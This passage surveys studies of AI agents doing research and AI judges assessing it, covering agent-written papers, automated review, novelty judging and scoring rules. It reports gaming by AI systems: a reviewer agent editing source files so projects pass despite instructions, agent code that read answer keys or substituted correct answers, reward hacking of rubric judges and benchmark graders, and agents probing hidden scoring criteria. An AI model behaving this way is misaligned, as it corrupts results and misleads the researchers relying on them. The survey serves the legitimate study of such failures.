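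Some teams report their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes agents' attempts at four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a published paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports all five of its evaluation runs. Outside AI reviewers judged all five resulting papers to be at or near workshop standard, though they read only the papers, not the code.

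The successful paper in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* appeared at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required AI to do most of the research and the first round of reviewing. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* reports that the conference accepted 48 of 314 papers. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped with reviewing, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

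People assessed only the submissions that AI reviewers had ranked highest, so the process couldn't show whether the AI reviewers had rejected good papers. People could check this by reviewing a random sample of the rejected papers. In Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers promised to publish the AI reviews and the prompts behind them.

### A Society of AI Scientists

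A much larger collection of agent-written papers appeared in November 2026. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, covers 936 studies that agents from 35 laboratories wrote over 12 weeks. Maier (2026) describes the project in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms, reviewed one another's work, and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Most of the studies trained or tested small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

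The agents kept good records. When some of them recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Negative results were also common, with only 22.6% of the studies reporting support for their main hypothesis.

To compare this work with human research, Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts, without the authors' names, and scored them out of 10:

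| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from papers by humans. The advantage is therefore better evidence that the procedure helps than that AI scientists in general have an advantage.

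The scores also depend on judges that saw only text. Ahmad and colleagues separately tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges on papers with the words scrambled, and all of them failed. A reviewer who follows a paper's argument should pass this test easily. If the two Gemini judges shared this weakness, they may have rewarded papers for looking careful.

The project's own data give a reason to doubt the score for claim calibration. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this result as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic error, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Human authors often make the same mistake, so the agents could still be better calibrated than people, but the overclaiming in so many abstracts makes their two-point lead hard to trust.

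The second comparison concerned continual learning, which means teaching a model new material without making it forget the old. It set the agents' 125 main studies on this subject against 166 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026:

| Share of papers that | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

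In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and then stopped. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) comes from the novelty finding, which is based far more on this comparison than on the 0.39-point difference in the Gemini scores.

The comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had passed a selective review and the agents' studies had not. If conferences accept a quarter of submissions and none of the rejected papers introduced anything new, the share of all human submissions that did would be 0.25 × 90% = 22.5%, about the same as the agents' 20%. Many rejected papers surely do propose new methods, so a real gap probably remains, but its size is unknown until someone compares the agents' work with unselected human papers on the same subject.

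### Turning criticisms into code

In the project's final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Maier reports a trial in which the journal's text-only referees reviewed 16 drafts with known flaws. They caught the flaw in 11 drafts, but raised the identical objection to ten of the corrected versions.

If those ten objections were mistakes, the referees were right about 17 of the 32 drafts (53%), barely better than guessing. The corrected papers described the limitation, but the referees apparently couldn't distinguish an admitted weakness from a hidden one. This could discourage authors from disclosing problems.

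Running code gave much clearer answers. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' criticisms were useful as suggestions for what to test. A major criticism was more than twice as likely as a minor one to overturn the conclusion, but readers couldn't tell from the text alone which half of the major criticisms were right. Anyone who ignored the minor ones would have missed 24 fatal problems. These figures count criticisms rather than papers, so several may concern the same study. A badly written script could also overturn a sound conclusion.

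Reading the code helped even without running it. When the referees stopped during an outage, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

### Review that reruns the experiments

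Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested this kind of review against human experts. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code to assess research on the internal workings of neural networks. It fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions about three matters:

- **Coherence:** whether the claims fit the results and the code fits the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same results.
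- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for another model or new data.

MechEvalAgent used checklists to evaluate 30 projects. In ten, an agent had repeated a published study, and in another ten, an agent had explored an open question. People had written the last ten. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project to complete the same checklists. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for agents' projects and about an hour for people's.

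The system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of verdicts. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 others. In one project, a report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun produced 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert had missed this. The 20 failures that only the experts found included a misreported figure of +0.13. The report presented it as an average over a whole task, but it came from one part of the task.

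Kappa helps interpret the 80% agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. The 51 and 20 disagreements total 71. If each is one checklist verdict and together they make up just under a fifth of all verdicts, there were at least 355 verdicts and kappa is a little above 0.5. That is higher than the 0.33 between NeurIPS committees, but agreeing on whether code runs is also easier than agreeing on whether a paper deserves publication.

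Some of the 51 extra failures may not be real. The team ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, and the errors were independent, the three runs together would wrongly fail about 14%. Some disagreements were about style, such as whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant. The experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three experts were also the paper's authors. Only one expert graded each project, so there is no rate of agreement between experts to compare with the 80%.

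Agreement fell to about 45% when the system could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it. Part of this drop was inevitable, because the report alone can't show whether the code runs. The restricted versions tended to answer "fail" when they lacked the information to decide. With access to the code, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files in early tests to make a project pass, despite instructions not to. The team had to restrict its access and monitor the files for changes.

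### Choosing between research proposals

Reviewers have to judge a research proposal before there are any experiments to rerun. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. Models had to identify which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the team kept only the pairs in which they strongly preferred one proposal.

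The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. The test had only 92 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 69%. The model was probably worse than an experienced researcher and may have been no better than guessing.

The human figure is probably too high, since the team removed pairs on which people felt unsure. It also measures agreement with Baig and colleagues' researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both people and the model. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, so the test measures quick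 judgements better than careful ones.

### AI judges of novelty

Novelty is where AI judges and experts differ most clearly. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the background papers behind published computer-science studies and asked for five research questions. They compared the best of the five with the question the human authors had pursued. For 50 studies, two AI judges and two experts, who didn't know which question was whose, decided which was less obvious:

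| Reviewer | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They suspected that the questions were framed as research gaps but were not very original.

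The design favours GPT-5.5 in the AI judges' results because five of its questions were ranked against a single human question. A judge that ranked all six at random would put one of GPT-5.5's questions first 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% could therefore come from uninformative scores rather than a preference for AI-written questions.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, supports this reading. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the studies, but both usually preferred the authors' question, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance and their kappa was only about 0.2. Kappa between either expert and either AI judge was 0.03 to 0.06. Experts are noisy judges of which questions are less obvious, and these AI judges agreed with them on individual studies barely more often than expected by chance.

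An AI judge's verdict can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired ideas from papers that ICLR reviewers had praised as original with simple AI-generated ideas. In one prompt, they told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. A second prompt didn't mention the reviewers. Omitting them changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy from near 100% to below 50%.

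The labels rest on an assumption that the AI-generated ideas were less novel. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of the ideas agreed with the labels every time, including on 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. The judges' inconsistency is a problem whether or not the labels are correct, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. When the researchers used the judges to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker AI model, a new prompt also changed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average.

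More elaborate judges did not solve the problem. The AI Scientist-v2's novelty judge, which searches the literature before deciding, scored lower than the cheapest simple prompt. Searching sometimes led a judge to dismiss an original combination because it had found each part separately. Some of the novelty checks described earlier recognised disguised copies well, but judging how original an idea is appears to be much harder.

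The wording of an abstract may also bias AI reviewers. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles from a UK assessment of university research. Abstracts that explicitly claimed novelty got higher ChatGPT scores on average, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was greater for originality than for significance or rigour. This doesn't prove that the claims raised the scores, because researchers with more original work may claim novelty more often. Scoring the same abstracts with and without the claims would test for an effect. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that AI judges were also biased towards rating ideas as moderately novel, even when the judges' reasoning resembled a person's.

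One remedy is to train AI judges on human ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on the ratings came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The scientists also tended to favour ideas that resembled their own, so a judge trained on their ratings may learn to mark down unfamiliar ideas. The same bias could affect authors who grade an agent's answer to their own research question.

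## How scoring rules change what agents do

A biased reviewer misjudges individual papers, and if developers use it to train or choose their agents, the bias can also affect everything those agents later write.

Developers can train the model to do more of whatever scored well. They can also leave the model unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of many outputs, or the highest-scoring version of the agent's instructions and harness. Or they can let the agent see its score while it works, and it may then change its plan to raise the score. The two agents in InnovationEval did this when they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the one that scored highest by chance.

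### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most scores track quality only roughly. Trying to raise a score usually improves quality at first, but after a while the easiest way to gain points may be to exploit the scoring rules in ways that don't improve quality.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical questions. A cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

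The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Many of the criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was well organised, which a model can satisfy on any question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary.

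Strictness alone would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the answers changed, and it isn't a substitute for human experts. The training score also gave no sign that the researchers should have stopped at step 240. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a score's accuracy matters most among the best outputs, because training and selection both favour whatever scores highest. A judge can therefore agree with experts on most papers and still be a bad target for training or selection if it misjudges the best ones.

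### Training an agent on paper replication

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a scientific agent with an AI judge's scores. They built 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. For each task, a program using Gemini 2.5 Pro removed one figure showing results from the paper, and the researchers checked every task by hand. The agent receives the rest of the paper and has to produce the missing figure by running the experiment. (Falck and colleagues call this replication, but in the terms used here it is reproduction with rebuilt code.)

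The agent has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a high-end GPU. It often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim, so an exact match with the original figure would be the wrong standard. Claude Opus 4.7 instead writes a rubric for each task, without access to the figure, that covers five questions:

- Does the new figure resemble the original?
- Do the results support the paper's claim?
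- Does the code carry out the experiment that the paper describes?
- Did the agent make good use of its computing budget?
- Did it follow its instructions and avoid cheating?

The agent can't read the rubric. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of the agent's work, and it can rerun the code. It scores each question between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the average.

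The agent, Faraday, uses the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to plan the research and delegates the programming to Codex. In the final stages, training worked like this:

1. Faraday attempts each of ten tasks eight times.
2. The judge grades every attempt three times. The average of the three scores is the attempt's reward, which reduces the effect of one erratic judgement.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other seven attempts at the same task.
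4. The judge estimates how much each turn, or step in the agent's work, contributed to the result.
5. The program adjusts the model so that choices from above-average attempts become more likely and choices from below-average attempts become less likely. Turns that contributed more have a larger effect.

For each turn, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on:

credit = turn's weight × (attempt's reward − average reward of the other seven)

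Suppose one attempt scores 0.7 and the other seven average 0.5, a difference of 0.2. If the judge gives a weight of 2 to the turn in which Faraday chose the experiment, that turn gets a credit of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A turn spent tidying the figure, with a weight of 0.5, gets 0.1. Without the weights, both turns would get 0.2.

The weights also kept the training stable. When the researchers removed them late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps. But Faraday learned without the weights or the triple grading until the last 169 of its 659 training steps.

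### What Faraday's gains show

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 tasks it had trained on and 60% of 68 new ones. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. On the new tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same model in the same harness was the weakest agent tested, so the harness and the help from Codex don't explain the gain. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely narrowed its gap with Faraday.

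The judge used to train Faraday also graded the new tasks. These came from fields outside Faraday's training, such as weather forecasting and materials science, so its success there can't come from memorising the training tasks. But a habit that this judge scores highly would raise the score in any field. On the training tasks, Faraday's lead over Claude came from the depth of its experiments, its support for the paper's claims and its figures' resemblance to the originals. The two were about level on honesty and on following the paper's method. Figure resemblance is probably the easiest of these to improve without doing better science.

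Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from people who had a PhD or were working towards one, and who didn't know which agent had made which attempt. In 76 of the rankings, people compared attempts on which the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler AI judge that used one general prompt for every task. They agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.109). People also agreed only weakly with one another, so this part of the study couldn't have validated the rubric judge very precisely.

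The other 41 rankings compared Faraday with Claude and GPT-5.5. People put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), far more often than chance. But the comparison included only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both rivals. The rankings are good evidence that Faraday's largest leads are mostly real, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show people would prefer it on a typical task. Faraday had also trained on 18 of the 29 tasks in this comparison. Ranking a random sample of the new tasks would be a much better test.

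The code provides some evidence that doesn't depend on subjective judgment. One figure tested whether an agent playing a computer game could reuse skills it had learned earlier. Claude's best attempt hard-coded the skills, so it didn't test whether the agent could reuse learned ones, while Faraday's agent had to learn them. But the researchers found such examples by looking where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

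### Selecting agents by score

Training a model is expensive, so many developers instead rewrite the instructions, notes or code around it and keep the changes that raise its score. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods on six models in 1,030 separate runs. They hypothesize that the methods do produce improvements, but that the scores are too noisy to identify them.

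Researchers generated sets of 100 "skills", or written advice for an agent, and tested them on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing computer commands. Some skills helped. Choosing the best one for each task would have raised the success rate about three points more than luck could explain. But when the researchers compared two skills by scoring one attempt with each, the higher score identified the better skill only 49.7% of the time. AI judges that read the full record of each attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time, so both methods were no better than chance.

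These errors build up when a method selects repeatedly. Over several rounds, the scores two methods used to choose changes rose by 7 to 9 points. When Zeng and colleagues tested the same versions eight times each, the real change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

A simple model shows why this can happen. Let T be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and E the standard deviation of the measurement error. If both follow bell curves, then on average:

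real gain = apparent gain × T² ÷ (T² + E²)

Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation (T) of 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation (E) of 4 points. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates will then appear about 8.4 points above average but will really be about 1.7 points above it. Testing every candidate four times and averaging the results would halve E and raise the real gain to about 2.6 points, but it would take four times as many tests.

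Some published gains are too large for noise to explain, so Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest ones on 12 benchmarks. They read the improved instructions, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible, and added only that rule to the original agent. Where the original gain was above three points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of it. In most cases the rule exploited a fault in the grading. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on five of the benchmarks:

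| Benchmark | Fault in the test | Original gain (points) | Gain from one rule | Original gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | The grader accepts only a bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | The grader treats every formula as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | The option that mentions a "stronger result" is always right | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
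| OfficeQA | The instructions don't ask for a bare value, but the grader expects one | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | The grader rejects right answers in different words | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

Across the tests the researchers repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The agents had mostly learned to satisfy the grader, although most of the HotpotQA gain remained because the agent had become better at finding documents.

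The study's data suggest that selection doesn't always stall. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, two methods that rewrote the agent's code raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 67% to at least 97%. The researchers found no fault in that benchmark's grading, but they checked it using only the methods that rewrite text. The coin-toss result also comes from a single benchmark of general computer tasks, so it may not apply to research in which a program can score each candidate exactly.

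### Rewarding benchmark gains

An agent rewarded for raising a benchmark score may look for faults in the grader, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests, or stop trying difficult ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers trained a model to propose ideas, which an automated system turned into code and ran. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, explains that in one version the reward was the resulting accuracy, or zero if the idea failed to run. Training raised the average reward but not the highest.

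*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) adds that the ideas became simpler and less varied, and that ideas with longer reasoning were less likely to run. Suppose an ambitious idea would score 0.7 but has a 30% chance of running, while a simple one would score 0.5 and has a 95% chance. The expected rewards are 0.21 and 0.48, so training favours the simple idea even though the ambitious one could lead to a better result. One remedy is to improve the code-writing system so it can carry out more complex ideas.

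The usual protection against tuning to a benchmark is to test the agent on fresh tasks, which also need a separately built grader. In Zeng and colleagues' study, agents kept their gains on tasks set aside for the final test because the same faulty grader marked those too. Faraday's new tasks have a similar weakness. Writing new tasks and building a separate grader both take expert time, and changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare.

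### Rewarding reviewers' approval

An agent rewarded for good reviews may learn to include whatever reviewers look for, whether or not it improves the research. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge scoring the answers. At regular intervals, they checked whether three stronger judges agreed that the model met the criteria it had just started to get credit for. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

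The judges often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or when it discussed the right topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge may even give a high mark for something the answer leaves out.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After training with the strong judge, the model gave answers that were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant than the original model's. Reviewers using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while reviewers without it preferred the original's. A scientific agent trained this way might learn to mention every control and limitation without running better experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations already tended to answer criticism by adding caveats.

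Changing or hiding the criteria makes them harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without raising the cost of judging. On science questions, when about half were left out, the stronger judge's scores fell by 16 points instead of 22. Regular grading by the stronger judge would probably help more, but it costs 20 times as much.

Hiding the rubric, as Replica does, stops an agent from copying its wording into a report, but the agent can still learn the judge's general preferences from thousands of rewards. Hiding it also makes failures harder to interpret, since an agent may have left something out only because nobody asked for it. Some agents may also look for the hidden criteria. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of METR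 and Redwood Research, found that agents in a security incident seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how they were scored.

### Rewarding agreement with published findings

Agents that earn points for matching published results have an incentive to keep adjusting an experiment until it matches. Replica creates some of this incentive because one of its five questions is whether the results support the paper's claim. Falck and colleagues limited the risk by choosing respected, highly cited papers. They expect a larger collection to include results that don't hold up and to need judges able to recognise them.

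One of the researchers' additional tests shows the difficulty. They had Claude Opus 4.8 create 20 tasks by rewriting papers, and in half of them it changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. One rewritten paper asserted that a correction step in Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, is unnecessary. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks, which the researchers cautiously take as a sign that Faraday can innovate.

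But many of the reversed claims are probably false, so a sound experiment should often contradict the rewritten paper. Faraday might have earned its scores by testing the claims properly and reporting the contradiction, or by finding settings in which a false claim appeared to be true. The overall scores don't show which it did, and nobody had compared the judge's scores with human scores on this kind of task.

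Evaluators can reduce the pressure to agree by giving credit for sound negative results. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system in which agents compete for computing time and AI reviewers choose proposals before anyone knows the results. An agent that proposes to test a claim keeps its computing time whether or not the claim holds up. Several groups of agents tested whether growing a language model from a smaller trained one saves computing time, and they didn't all reach the same answer. An agent's record may affect how much computing time it gets later, and Asaria and colleagues haven't settled whether a well-run negative result should count as a success in that record.

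An agent can also easily produce a poor negative result by running a weak experiment, finding nothing and stopping, as one did in the shadow evaluations. An evaluator could ask the agent to add an effect of known size to the data and show that its method detects the effect. This would require more runs, and someone would still have to decide how large an effect the experiment should be able to detect.

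### Rewarding novelty alone

An agent rewarded only for novelty could score well by solving the wrong problem, as in Bhushan and colleagues' comparison, or by exploiting a fault in the grader. Scoring rules should therefore reward novelty only if the work is also honest and useful.

Replica averages its scores, so honesty counts for only a fifth of the total. In principle, an attempt with zero for honesty could still score 0.8, though a judge that noticed invented data would probably mark down the experiment too. An integrity gate like the one in *Into the Unknown* would enforce the honesty requirement by giving zero to any submission that failed it. Clean replay can automate part of this gate.

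The main drawback of a strict gate is that an agent in training may rarely pass it. Only 16% of the submissions in *Into the Unknown* passed. If Faraday passed at that rate, and its attempts were independent, all eight attempts at a task would fail about 26% of the time. All eight would then score zero, so the training program would have no better attempt to learn from. The six agents that never passed in *Into the Unknown* would have learned nothing. Developers could begin with a gate that blocks only invented results, give partial credit for lesser faults such as missing records, and tighten the rules as the agent improves.
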